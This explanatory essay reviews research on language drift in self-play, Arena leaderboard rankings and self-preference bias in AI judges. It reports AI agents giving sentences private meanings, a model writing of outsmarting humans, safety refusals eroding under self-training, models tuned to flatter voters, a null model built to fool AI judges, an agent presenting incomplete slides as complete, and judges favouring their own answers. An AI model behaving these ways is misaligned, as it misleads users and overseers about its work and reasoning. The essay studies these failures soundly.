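In *Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding*, Lee, Cho and Kiela (2019) measured language drift with a translation relay. One agent translated a French sentence into English, and a second translated the English into German. Both had already learned to translate, but the joint training rewarded them only for good German. The researchers scored the translations with BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation on a scale of 0 to 100.

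| Training | German | English in the middle |
|---|---|---|
| Before joint training | 16.30 | 27.18 |
| Only the second agent learns | 22.37 | 27.18 |
| Both agents learn | 24.51 | 12.38 |
| Both learn, with language and image checks | 27.86 | 26.24 |

Judged only by the German, the system improved steadily. But training only the second agent, which left the English unchanged, gained 6 of those 8 points. The last row adds two rewards to the first agent's training. One favours sentences that are likely under a language model trained on English, and the other favours sentences that match a picture of the scene. The language-model reward alone could favour fluent English about the wrong subject, so the picture reward helps preserve the meaning. With both rewards, the English was nearly as good as before, and the German was better than when the English was free to drift.

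Agents trained together can give ordinary English sentences private meanings. In a game from *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020), a speaker describes one of two pictures and a listener has to pick it out. A speaker that invented its own language succeeded 98% of the time with the listener it had trained with, but only 50% of the time with people, which is no better than chance. In another version, the speaker could only choose among captions that humans had written for the picture. When training also adjusted how both agents processed images, the agent listener succeeded 96% of the time and people 88%. In one round the speaker chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures. The agent listener still picked the right one, apparently because the pair had given the sentence an extra meaning that a person reading it would not have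 seen.

The most successful approach without human captions at test time froze a captioning model trained on human descriptions and trained only the choice among 20 captions it produced. The best such speaker succeeded 86% of the time with people, compared with 78% for ordinary captioning. Here, reward from another agent made the system more useful to humans because the reward could affect which sentence the speaker chose but not what the words meant. Lu, Singhal and colleagues (2020), in *Countering Language Drift with Seeded Iterated Learning*, reduced drift another way, by repeatedly copying an agent, training the copy on the task, and having the original imitate samples of the copy's output.

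### Self-play with a computer as referee

Self-play doesn't need a partner with shared habits when a computer checks the answers, as in *Absolute Zero*. One model plays both proposer and solver. The proposer writes a short program and an input, and Python runs it to get the output. The solver then sees two of the three and has to work out the missing one: the output, an input that would produce it, or the program itself. For that last task it gets several example inputs and outputs. Python checks the solver's answer, which earns 1 if it's right. If the solver succeeds on a fraction s of its attempts, the proposer gets

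0 if s = 0 or s = 1, and 1 − s otherwise

so a task that the solver gets right one time in eight earns the proposer 0.875, while an impossible one earns nothing. The proposer can't profit from unsolvable puzzles, as it could if the reward were simply for beating the solver.

The gains carried over to tests the model hadn't created. The average score of Qwen2.5-7B-Coder, a model with 7 billion parameters, rose from 40.2 to 50.4 on standard coding and mathematics benchmarks. Its mathematics score rose from 23.9 to 39.1, even though it had practised only on code. It beat comparable models that had trained on tens of thousands of human-selected examples. Larger models gained more than smaller ones. "Zero data" describes only this stage of training, because the model had already learned from a great deal of human text and code.

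Running a program checks one input at a time, while a proof checker can confirm that the program meets its specification on every input the specification covers. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) cites a self-play system built on this idea, *Propose, Solve, Verify* by Wilf and colleagues. But a proof can't show that the specification describes what a user needs.

*Absolute Zero* reports nothing like the drift in the translation relay. When the trained models wrote programs, they often added step-by-step plans as comments, which make the code easier to follow. Their answers also got longer, especially when they had to find an input by trial and error. Python checks the solver's answers, so a private code shared with the proposer wouldn't help the solver get them right. But the reward also doesn't depend on whether anyone can read the reasoning. One Llama model trained this way wrote that its aim was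 to "outsmart all these groups of intelligent machines and less intelligent humans". The researchers called this an "uh-oh moment", though a single odd passage is weak evidence about what a model will do.

There is better evidence that the effects of safety training decline during self-training. *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors* (2026) tracked how often three models from different families refused requests during 500 steps of self-training, using either Absolute Zero or another method. Refusal rates began at 96–99%, fell by 15 to 20 points in the first 200 steps, and ended around 70–75%. Refusals are only a stand-in for safety, but a fall this large in all three families is hard to attribute to one badly trained model.

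The harm to the model looks more like a side effect of training hard on one skill than of self-play in particular. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Coder with Absolute Zero, and its safe rate afterwards was 63.5%. The researchers then trained the original model to imitate the correct solutions from the same self-play run, without any self-play of its own, and its safe rate was even lower, at 52.25%. They also examined the tasks and solutions and concluded that bad examples were probably not the cause.

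Self-play can also make models safer when the game rewards safety. Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, had one model both write attacks and defend against them, and its safety scores improved. But another model judged the results, so these gains, unlike Absolute Zero's, depend on that model's judgment.

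### What separates the successes from the failures

Self-play can work in games with more than two players. It has produced superhuman play in six-player poker, where the two-player guarantee doesn't apply, although DORA did badly in seven-player Diplomacy. Bakhtin and colleagues describe six-player poker as highly adversarial, and a player can do well in it without an ally. In Diplomacy, a player needs other people to make matching moves. Mixed teams of humans and AI agents also did well in the video game *Dota 2*, though Carroll and colleagues suspect this was due more to the agents' individual skill than to their teamwork.

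Self-play therefore carries over to people best when success doesn't depend on habits that only the training partners share. Python runs a program the same way whoever wrote it, so a model that gets better at predicting a program's output has learned something a user can rely on. An agent that cooks or talks with a partner has to fit in with that partner, and in those cases self-play had to be supplemented with human data, relabelled games or a wide range of partners.

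Python can reliably check a model's code, but the result doesn't depend on whether the model refuses dangerous requests. A developer who wants to keep those refusals has to test for them separately and, if they become less frequent, train for them too.

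## How far do arena rankings track quality?

Arena ranks AI models by having its visitors vote on questions no program can settle, such as which of two cover letters is better. It opened in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and took its present name in January 2026. By June 2026 it had collected more than 82 million votes and had over 10 million visitors a month, according to its chief executive, Angelopoulos, in *$100M in eight months*. It earns money at a rate of $100 million a year by selling evaluations, including to labs whose models it ranks. A company press release, *LMArena Raises $150 Million*, names OpenAI, Google and xAI among the labs that use its evaluations to improve their models.

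### From votes to a ranking

Visitors see the two models' names only after voting, and Arena's *FAQ* says that votes cast with the names visible don't count towards the ranking. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) describes a filter for requests that are repeated too often, which removes about 10% of votes, and another for attempts to make a model reveal its name, which removes less than 4%. A third filter excludes people whose voting looks arbitrary. Arena then fits Bradley–Terry strengths to the remaining votes and publishes them on an Elo-like scale.

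The leading scores are very close. For the week ending September 6, 2026, *AI大模型周榜*, from the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), listed Claude Fable 5 first with 1507 ± 5 points and Claude Opus 4.6 second with 1505 ± 4. All of the top ten scored at least 1492. A model with a 15-point lead is expected to win about 52% of votes, so a visitor comparing the first model with the tenth would barely notice a difference. Since November 2025, Arena has shown a range of possible ranks beside each model's position to make such near-ties visible.

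### Private entries and unequal data

In April 2025, researchers from the AI company Cohere and several universities accused the arena of favouring large developers. Their paper, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), combines records of 2 million comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. Cohere enters its own models in the arena, and the investigation began after its researchers noticed that one of its models was appearing less often than rival models.

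Singh and colleagues' main complaint concerned unreleased models. A developer could enter several versions under code names, see how each scored, and publish only the best. Between January and March 2025, they traced 27 such versions to Meta and 10 to Google. Meta had another 16 in the arena's separate ranking for models that handle images. They found none from academic labs.

Large developers also got more data. A company that runs its own model sees every request the arena sends to it and can learn from them what voters ask for. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all arena data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, whose files anyone can download, had received 29.7% between them. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in up to 34% of comparisons, while no model from Reka, a small startup, ever exceeded 3.3%.

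The arena had also retired many models without announcing it. Its public code listed 47 as retired, but Singh and colleagues found 205 that had almost stopped appearing. Retiring models can distort the ranking because visitors' requests change. Requests in Russian, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024, and a retired model that is good at Russian can't benefit. In a simulation with four models and two kinds of task, retiring one model halfway through changed the order of the others.

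To test how much training on arena data helps, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model, varying only the share of training examples that came from the arena. They tested the copies on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult requests from arena users, and on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects. For Arena-Hard, they used OpenAI's GPT-4o to choose between each copy's answer and one from Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

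| Arena share of training data | Win rate on Arena-Hard | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but the MMLU score hardly moved. Singh and colleagues took this as a sign of overfitting, meaning that the model had adapted to the arena without getting better in general. But MMLU is a limited check on general improvement, because chat examples could make a model more helpful without teaching it the facts that a multiple-choice exam tests. The experiment is better evidence that arena data helps with arena-like requests. Some of these requests recur, with 7.3% of those from December 2024 reappearing word for word the next month.

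### Why the best of many entries looks better than it is

Suppose a developer enters several identical copies of a model whose true rating is 1300. Each score rests on a limited number of votes, so it misses the true rating by some random amount, with a standard deviation of 10 points. If the developer publishes only the highest score, the average result is

| Copies entered | Published score |
|---|---|
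| 1 | 1300 |
| 2 | 1306 |
| 10 | 1315 |
| 27 | 1320 |

A model with a published arena score of 1320 may be no better than one with 1300. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B in the arena. One scored 1069 and the other 1052, and four other models ranked between them.

New votes after release reduce the error. If the model that reached 1320 by luck then doubles its vote count, the new votes average out at 1300, and the combined score falls to about 1310.

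Real developers enter versions whose true ratings differ. If those ratings also vary with a standard deviation of 10 points, the best of 27 scores will on average be about 28 points above the typical version. About 14 of those points are luck. The other 14 are real and will remain after any number of new votes, but they measure skill at winning votes. A version would gain the same 14 points whether it won by being more accurate or more flattering.

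### LMArena's reply

In *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, LMArena welcomed some of the paper's recommendations but disputed most of its main charges.

| Charge | LMArena's answer | How the two compare |
|---|---|---|
| Open models get little of the data | Their share is 40.9%, and the critics had left out open-weight models | Singh and colleagues' shares for open-weight and fully open-source models add up to 38.6% |
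| Private testing can add 100 points | That came from a simulation with an arbitrary spread; the real effect is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and it fades | Singh and colleagues give 100 points for 10 versions in one passage and 50 points for 20 in another |
| Identical models get different scores | The margins of error overlap | They do, and this noise is what makes picking the best score worthwhile |
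| Big labs get special treatment | Anyone may test as many versions as capacity allows, and Cohere tested 9, more than OpenAI or xAI | LMArena's comparison leaves out Meta |
| The testing policy was unstated | It had been public since March 2024 | LMArena promised to add explicitly that developers may test several versions |
| Arena data can raise performance by 112% | The test used an AI judge and no human votes | This is correct, and the effect on human votes remains unknown |

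LMArena also argued that any sizeable boost has to come from a better model, and that helping developers find their best version is good. That is fair for the part of the gain that remains after new votes come in, provided that winning votes is the same as serving users. LMArena explained the uneven appearances by saying that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

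The two sides disagree about the number of points partly because they make different assumptions. In the example above, cutting the noise from 10 points to 5 and entering 50 copies would inflate the score by about 11 points, which matches LMArena's figure. A larger figure would require noisier scores or versions that really differ. LMArena's reply didn't contest that there were 27 versions, but nobody outside Meta and the arena has their scores, so the size of Meta's advantage is still unsettled. It is also unclear whether small developers knew they could test several versions, though LMSYS (2024), the research group then behind the arena, had published a policy that offered anonymous testing of unreleased models.

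The arena has since changed some of its rules. In July 2025 it revised how it gives less weight to comparisons that come up often. In September 2025 it started marking scores based on votes from anonymous testing as preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy in force since April 2026, also provides a public list of retired models. But it still lets developers test several unreleased versions, receive the results privately, and withdraw versions. Singh and colleagues had asked the arena to publish every score and suggested a limit of three versions at a time, but the policy includes neither measure.

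### What else wins votes

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, an arena entry called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental reached second place, behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident* recounts that people who tried the official release found it lacked the expressive, emoji-filled style of the arena version. Meta had labelled the entry experimental, but LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's comparisons and added the public version to the arena. Its current policy requires a developer that gets an early ranking to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release.

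New votes for the experimental version couldn't have solved this problem, because voters may really have preferred it. The arena had already seen something similar with formatting. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced a correction called style control, which adds terms for style to the usual formula. For length alone, it is

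log-odds that A beats B = r_A − r_B + g × (length of A − length of B) ÷ (length of A + length of B)

where g measures how much voters favour longer answers, whoever wrote them. Dividing by the total keeps the difference in proportion. An answer of 520 tokens (words or pieces of words) against one of 500 gives 0.02, but 40 against 20 gives 0.33. If g were 0.6, doubling the length of an answer would turn an even match into a 55% chance of winning. The fit estimates g from all the votes together with the strengths, so a wordy model gets no credit for wins that its length explains. Similar terms cover headings, bold text and lists.

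Length mattered most among the style features. With style control on, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose in the rankings.

Arena later adjusted its rankings for emojis and tone as well as formatting. To measure tone, it used Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash to sort answers into five levels from very negative to very positive. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, probably because some visitors ask a chatbot to insult them for fun. After the adjustment, the experimental Llama 4 dropped in the ranking and the plainer Claude 3.7 rose. So style explains part of Llama's second place, though these votes can't show exactly how much.

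A model can be cheerful without agreeing with users who are wrong. Arena told Gemini to ignore the users' messages when judging tone, so its labels can't be used to identify which models agreed with users at the expense of the truth.

### What style control misses

All these corrections rest on votes that people happened to cast, not on an experiment that varied style while holding the content fixed. Li and colleagues note that on a reasoning question, an answer that works through the steps may be both longer and better, so correcting for length could also remove credit for quality. The corrections also cover only the features that somebody has thought to count. In May 2026, Arena found that visitors who were moved from an ordinary chat into a comparison favoured the answer on the left, and also favoured models from the same developer as the one used earlier in the chat. Arena added a term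 for each of these effects.

Confident errors in plain prose are a harder problem because voters may believe them. In July 2026, Arena tested for such errors by having AI search agents check more than 2 million claims from real conversations against the web. About 87% of the claims in ordinary text conversations were true. Higher preference scores correlated only weakly with higher accuracy. Anthropic's models were generally more popular, while OpenAI's newest models were generally more accurate.

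The trend over time is closer to a test of alignment drift. Preference scores have climbed for nearly every developer, but Arena found that only OpenAI's flagship models had also become steadily more accurate. The accuracy of Google's and Anthropic's flagship models stayed about the same over the past year. The gap between votes and accuracy, which is one part of what users need, is therefore growing, but it is mild because accuracy mostly held steady. Newer models may also be more useful in ways that fact-checking can't measure.

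Arena now offers a ranking, off by default, that weights accuracy at 25% and votes at 75%. Arena's *How to see AI Rankings in Factuality Leaderboards* (2026) points out that putting all the weight on accuracy would reward a model that makes no claims.

Users can also miss failures in longer tasks, such as when an agent asked to turn all their notes into slides covers seven of the eight points but presents the file as complete. In November 2026, Arena stopped relying on users' complaints to find such failures for its Alignment Index, which ranks how reliably agents behave. AI judges from several labs now read each sampled session in full and flag it if a majority agree, according to Releasebot's *Arena AI Release Notes* (2026). Measured failure rates generally rose, partly because Arena also tightened its definitions, but the order of the models stayed broadly the same.

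Arena rankings also depend on who votes. Singh and colleagues note that arena users are disproportionately software developers and puzzle fans. A sample of 33,000 conversations included dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mentioned Chaucer. Style control doesn't correct for this skew, so a literature teacher can't rely on even the adjusted rankings to choose a model.

### When an AI casts the votes

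Human votes take days to collect, so researchers have built arenas in which a model does the voting. AlpacaEval, from 2023, had GPT-4 compare each model's answers with those of a fixed reference model. Its creators later added a correction for answer length, which raised its correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking from 0.94 to 0.98. Singh and colleagues cite a similar figure for Arena-Hard, a 98.6% correlation with human rankings.

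*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) showed that a benchmark that correlates highly with human rankings can still be exploited. Its "null model" gave the same irrelevant reply to every request, with text designed to confuse the judge about what it was comparing. The null model won 86.5% of comparisons on AlpacaEval, even with the length correction, and scored 83 out of 100 on Arena-Hard. A human voter would have rejected its reply at once. The high correlations came from models built to answer the question, so they don't show how the benchmarks would score an entry built to exploit the judge.

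GDPval-AA, the ranking based on office work, is a current example. Its first version relied on a single judge, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, according to systems-analysis.ru's *GDPval-AA v2*. Artificial Analysis now uses a panel, which makes the ranking less dependent on one model's judgments, but people still don't vote on the results.

Arena's own system, AutoEval, imitates its voters more directly. Arena trains a reward model on millions of past votes, has a new model answer real requests, and uses the reward model to choose between those answers and existing ones. Arena then turns these choices into a ranking with the same method it uses for human votes. To test AutoEval, Arena trained a reward model on votes through April 2026 and ranked the models released afterwards. The rank correlation with human votes was above 0.98. AutoEval picked the better of two models more than 90% of the time when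 they were over 10 points apart, and every time when the gap was over 15 points.

AutoEval's predicted scores are accurate enough to produce a shortlist within an hour, but they may not be accurate enough to order the best models, since the top ten in September were all within about 15 points of each other. Arena labels the predicted scores and updates them once enough people have voted. Even a perfect AutoEval would only predict what voters prefer, so if voters prefer a confident mistake, AutoEval would probably rate it highly too.

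## Do AI judges favour AI-written work?

GPT-4.1 grades answers to HealthBench, some of which come from other OpenAI models, and in many experiments a model grades its own answers. Self-preference is an AI judge's tendency to rate its own output, or that of related models, higher than it deserves. Measuring this tendency is hard because it requires knowing how good the answers are. A judge that nearly always picks its own answers may be right, if they are the best ones.

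Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, compared the obvious measure, how often a judge picks its own answer, with one that allows for quality. Eight recent models answered 620 questions that practising American doctors had asked. Each model then ranked all eight answers to every question, without seeing who wrote them. For each answer, the researchers calculated

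self-preference = average place from the other seven judges − place from the author's own judge

All the judges rank the same answer, so its quality can't explain differences between their rankings. The average ranks below are calculated from the published win rates and differences.

| Judge | Wins for its own answer | Place it gives its own answer | Place the others give it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
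| Claude Opus 5 | 99.4% | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 89.5% | 1.7 | 4.7 | 2.94 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.8% | 3.8 | 4.5 | 0.65 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 30.2% | 5.9 | 6.6 | 0.73 |

All eight judges ranked their own answers higher than the other judges did, by 1.22 places on average. Opus looks the most biased if only wins are counted, but the other judges also ranked its answers near the top. Opus raised its own answers by 0.97 places, while Sol raised its own by almost three. The figure for Opus may understate its bias, because it could raise its answers by only about one place and did so almost every time. Qwen looks less biased when only wins are counted because its answers were among the weakest and lost most comparisons even when Qwen was the judge, but it still ranked them higher than the other judges did.

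Raw marks can also mislead. On a scale of 0 to 5, GPT-5.6 Terra gave its own answers 0.75 points less than the other judges did, but still ranked them above 93.7% of rival answers. This can happen if a judge marks all answers harshly.

The preference was about as strong (1.26 places) when the judges ranked answers without a list of criteria. It was weaker, between 0.53 and 0.62 places, in 200 simulated consultations with patients. Doctors have not finished reviewing the answers, so these figures show that judges disagree with one another about their own work, but don't show that they are wrong. For example, a model that has information about an important drug trial will include it in its answer and rightly rank that answer highly.

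### When the correct answer is known

In *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and short programs, where a computer can check the answers. Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. On mathematics problems where exactly one of the two answers was correct, when the largest Qwen and Llama judges chose their own answer, it was the correct one more than 95% of the time. On the other two tasks the figure was 81–89%. Models that solved the problems better also judged the answers better.

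Most of the preference was therefore justified. But Qwen2.5-72B still chose its own answer 86% of the time in mathematics and 73% on the multiple-choice questions when it was wrong and the other model was right. These results are compatible because strong models are seldom wrong. Suppose a model is right on 95 of 100 disputed questions. If it chooses its own answer on all 95 and on 86% of the other five, it chooses its own answer about 99 times, and 96% of those choices are correct.

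A model that got a sum wrong may also be unable to spot the error when another model makes it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this by swapping answers. They took comparisons in which the judge's own answer was the worse one and replaced it with another model's answer that was also worse than the same rival. They then calculated

excess = chance of choosing its own worse answer − chance of choosing another model's worse answer

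They applied this to four earlier experiments, covering 37,448 comparisons. On average, 89.6% of the measured self-preference disappeared, but about half of the individual results stayed statistically significant, so the effect is real in many cases. For example, Llama-3.1-8B chose its own worse translations 42.4% of the time, only 3.1 points more often than it chose other models' worse translations. Some gaps stayed large. Qwen2.5-72B chose its own wrong answers on the multiple-choice questions 62% of the time, 19.3 points more often than it chose other models' wrong answers.

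There is some direct evidence that a judge's own mistakes matter. In *Verification Mirage* (2026), models checked answers to questions about medical images. They favoured their own answers over other models', on average more strongly when the answers were wrong than when they were right. A general preference for their own writing wouldn't explain that difference, but a model that misreads a scan is likely to misread it again when checking the answer.

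Someone studying whether models favour themselves should subtract the effect of this inability to spot errors, as Roytburg and colleagues did. But a developer who uses the judge's scores as a training reward shouldn't, because the model is rewarded for any wrong answer the judge accepts, whatever the reason.

Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, studied judges that mark one criterion at a time. They measured each judge's false-positive rate, the share of failed criteria that it wrongly marked as met, and divided the rate for its own work by the rate for work from unrelated models. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference.

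On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems where each criterion was a test the program had to pass, GPT-5's ratio was 20. GPT-5 was correct in 97% of its verdicts, so it rarely passed anyone's failed work, and a ratio of two small rates can easily be large. Its own failures may also be harder to spot. Among problems of similar difficulty, its ratio was still between 7 and 15 in three of the four difficulty bands. Nine of the twelve judges had ratios below 2. On simple instructions, such as writing without commas, nearly all the ratios were slightly above 1, but only two were clearly above it.

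One test of revision found no clear self-preference. Models decided whether to accept a correction to a draft that broke an instruction, after a program had confirmed that the correction fixed it. Models that had written the draft rejected good corrections about as often as models seeing it for the first time. The test was too small to rule out an effect of less than about 13 percentage points. Its task was also narrower than those in the other tests, since accepting a fix for one specific fault is easier than choosing between two complete answers.

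### Recognition and familiarity

An early explanation was that models recognise their own writing. Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, had models judge news summaries and found that models better at recognising their own summaries also favoured them more. This is a correlation, and part of the result failed the swapping test. When Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the models chose their own worse summaries 47–50% of the time. They chose other models' worse summaries 18 to 23 percentage points more often, so they showed no excess self-preference.

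Telling judges who wrote each answer also makes little difference. When Ansari and colleagues added the models' names for 200 of the medical questions, judges' average preference for their own answers fell slightly, from 1.24 places to 1.15. Hiding the names therefore doesn't remove the bias, and judges could still recognise their own style.

A model could also favour its own writing without recognising it. Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, based on the probabilities the model gives to possible next words. Predictable text has low perplexity. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) tested eight models and found that they tend to rate low-perplexity text more highly. A model's own writing is usually predictable to it, so this tendency would look like a preference for its own work.

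Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, tested this with four families of open-weight models: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. Judges evaluated answers from related models and from other families, but never their own. The judges gave text from their own family about twice the per-token probability they gave text from the others. Controlling for this difference cut the estimated preference for related models by 61%. Familiarity may cause the preference, or it may correlate with something else that related models share, such as a way of organising an argument. Pombal and colleagues found that self-preference was more closely linked to recognition and length than to perplexity, so it isn't clear which explanation matters most.

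### Are stronger models fairer judges?

Larger models show less self-preference than smaller ones, according to *Beyond the Surface* (2025), which used independent judgments of quality to separate merit from bias. Yet Chen and colleagues found that stronger models were more likely to back their own wrong answers. Both can be true, because the total damage depends on two numbers:

undeserved wins = share of comparisons the judge should lose × how often it picks itself in them

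Suppose a small model is judging its own answers against others. It should lose 70% of the comparisons but picks itself in 40% of those, so it gets undeserved wins in 28% of all comparisons. A larger model that should lose only 20%, but picks itself in 70% of those, gets undeserved wins in 14%. The larger model is more likely to pick itself when it should lose, but it gets half as many undeserved wins because it should lose less often.

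Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tried to compare only answers of equal quality. Two other models, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored answers from 20 models to 100 requests, and the researchers kept pairs whose scores were within 0.25 points on a ten-point scale. They showed judges each pair in both orders and counted how often a judge chose its own answer both times. They then subtracted how often it chose a given answer both times when neither was its own.

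Eight models favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three were close to neutral. LongCat-Flash-Chat chose itself 74.1% of the time against a baseline of 43.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 chose itself only 19.3% of the time against 42.2%. There were strong and weak models both among those that favoured themselves and among those that favoured others. Of the 13 that could reliably tell a good answer from a much worse one, six favoured themselves, four favoured others, and three were roughly neutral.

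Unlike Ansari's method, which compares different judges on the same answer, this one compares the same judge's verdicts on different answers, so it depends on the two scoring models having matched the answers well. If most judges would rate LongCat's answers slightly higher than the scoring models did, LongCat would look biased for agreeing with those judges. The two scoring models' rankings were only moderately correlated (0.66), though human experts agreed with 79.8% of the verdicts on whether answers were equal in a set of cases chosen to be close. The results are a good reason to test a judge before using it, but any one model's position on the list is less certain.

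### Relatives and preference leakage

Developers often avoid having a model judge itself, but a judge from the same family can cause similar trouble. The simple way to measure this is to compare a judge's support for its own family with its support for the others. Awuni and colleagues found that this mostly measures how good the family is: the result had a correlation of 0.95 with the quality of the answers. A simplified version of their model shows why:

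support = 50% + quality of the candidate's family + extra for this judge and candidate

A judge's support for its own family's answers can reflect their quality as well as favouritism. Comparing how several judges rate the same family's answers cancels out the effect of quality. The Yi judge, for example, gave Yi's answers 49.7% support, which looks neutral, but the other judges gave them only 42.1%. After this correction, judges from all four families favoured their own family's answers: Llama by 3.4 percentage points, Qwen and Yi by 7.6, and Gemma by 8.4.

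Two models can also be related through training data. Developers often train a new model on answers written by a stronger one, and the new model picks up some of the stronger one's habits. If the stronger model then serves as the judge, it may reward those habits, a problem called preference leakage. *Preference Leakage* (Dawei Li and colleagues, 2025), cited by Pombal and colleagues, showed that judges can favour models trained on data the judges had generated. Choosing a judge from another company doesn't necessarily prevent this, because the model being judged may have learned from that company's models. Pombal and colleagues suspect that most models are related to some degree, and say there is no settled way to measure how closely.

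Biases of this size can change a ranking. The average family advantage in Awuni's experiment was 6.7 points, while the median gap between adjacent entries in an AlpacaEval top ten was 1.09 points. On HealthBench, Pombal and colleagues found that GPT-5 scored itself more than 4 points out of 100 too high, compared with a panel's verdicts and after adjusting for its general strictness. The smallest Gemma model scored itself almost 11 points too high, while the Llama judges showed no strong preference for themselves or their family. The bias affected criteria about communication and emergency referrals more than criteria about accuracy. This matters in medicine, where telling someone to go to hospital may be the most important part of the answer.

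### AI writing against human writing

An AI judge may also have to choose between a person's work and a model's. In *AI AI Bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2024) studied this choice using 109 products from a shopping website and 100 scientific papers. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote new product descriptions from lists of features and new abstracts from the full papers. Eight models then compared the human and AI versions side by side and chose which product to recommend or which paper to include in a literature review. Research assistants chose between the same kinds of texts without knowing who had written them.

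| AI-written text | GPT-4 chose it | Range across the eight models | Research assistants preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products, by GPT-3.5 | 62% | 52–79% | 29% |
| Products, by GPT-4 | 88% | 53–95% | 28% |
| Papers, by GPT-3.5 | 60% | 50–67% | 46% |
| Papers, by GPT-4 | 77% | 52–82% | 60% |

People also preferred GPT-4's paper abstracts, so the models may have favoured them because they were better. On products, people's preferences differed sharply from the models'. The models were choosing a product rather than grading its description, and the product was the same either way, so they had no good reason to pick the one with the AI-written description so often. Laurito and colleagues call the product result discrimination and the paper result inconclusive.

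Self-preference can't be the whole explanation, because Mixtral-8x22B, from a different developer, chose GPT-4's product descriptions more often than any other model did, 95% of the time. AI systems may share stylistic preferences that people don't have. If so, a seller could lose sales to a competitor whose product is no better but whose listing was written by a chatbot. The models are old, though, and the human sample was a small group of research assistants rather than shoppers, so the size of the gap may be quite different today.

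This bias could keep people from getting jobs, because applicants use language models to polish their résumés and employers use them to screen those résumés. In a large experiment, models preferred résumés they had written themselves to ones written by people or by other models, even after controlling for the quality of the content. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants whose résumés came from the same model as the screener were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who had written their own. If 10 in 100 human-written résumés made the shortlist, about 12 to 16 in 100 résumés from the screener's model would. The disadvantage was largest in business jobs such as sales and accounting. Simple measures that made it harder for the screener to recognise its own writing cut the bias by more than half, which gives some support to the recognition explanation,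 at least for résumés.

### Length, order and corrections

Judges also respond to features unrelated to who wrote an answer, such as length. In the medical rankings, doubling an answer's length went with a rise of 1.31 places, slightly more than the average self-preference. For full consultations, the rise was 2.70 places. Longer answers may contain more useful advice, so this may not all be bias. But Ansari and colleagues also describe an experiment by Alvarez-Arenas and colleagues (2026) in which long answers still scored highly when paired with unrelated questions, which is hard to justify. Length doesn't seem to explain self-preference, at least on the single questions, where models favoured themselves less when their answers were longer than usual.

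The order of the answers can matter more than anything in them. Awuni and colleagues showed each pair to the judge twice, swapping the order, and in 55.4% of cases the winner changed. For the Gemma judge it was 78.8%. Random guessing can't produce this. If a judge picks a given answer with probability p each time, whatever the order, then

chance that the two verdicts differ = 2 × p × (1 − p)

which is never more than 50%. These judges were systematically following position, and in this experiment the first answer won 77.8% of the time.

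Most researchers deal with order bias by running both orders and counting a disagreement as a tie. That is fair to both answers, but it also hides other biases. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a judge that picks the first item 80% of the time whatever it says, and the AI-written one in 90% of the remaining cases. Averaged over both orders, it picks the AI text

0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 90% = 58%

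of the time, which looks like a mild preference. In their product test, GPT-4 chose the first item about 75% of the time and Llama-3-70B 83%, so the preference for AI text may be stronger than the table suggests.

Self-preference is harder to correct than order bias. Yang and colleagues had judges choose between two answers separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, then took the majority verdict. This reduced self-preference by 31.5% on average in four strongly biased models, and the judges could still tell good answers from bad ones. But the bias of one of the four, LongCat, fell by 69.9%, so the other three must have improved by less than 20% on average.

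Asking a judge to reason before it decides has had mixed results. Chen and colleagues found that it made judges less likely to favour their own wrong answers, and that models trained to reason at length improved most. Roytburg and colleagues, using their stricter baseline, found inconsistent effects, and Qwen models sometimes favoured themselves more after reasoning. The two findings may be consistent if reasoning mainly helps a judge notice mistakes, whoever made them.

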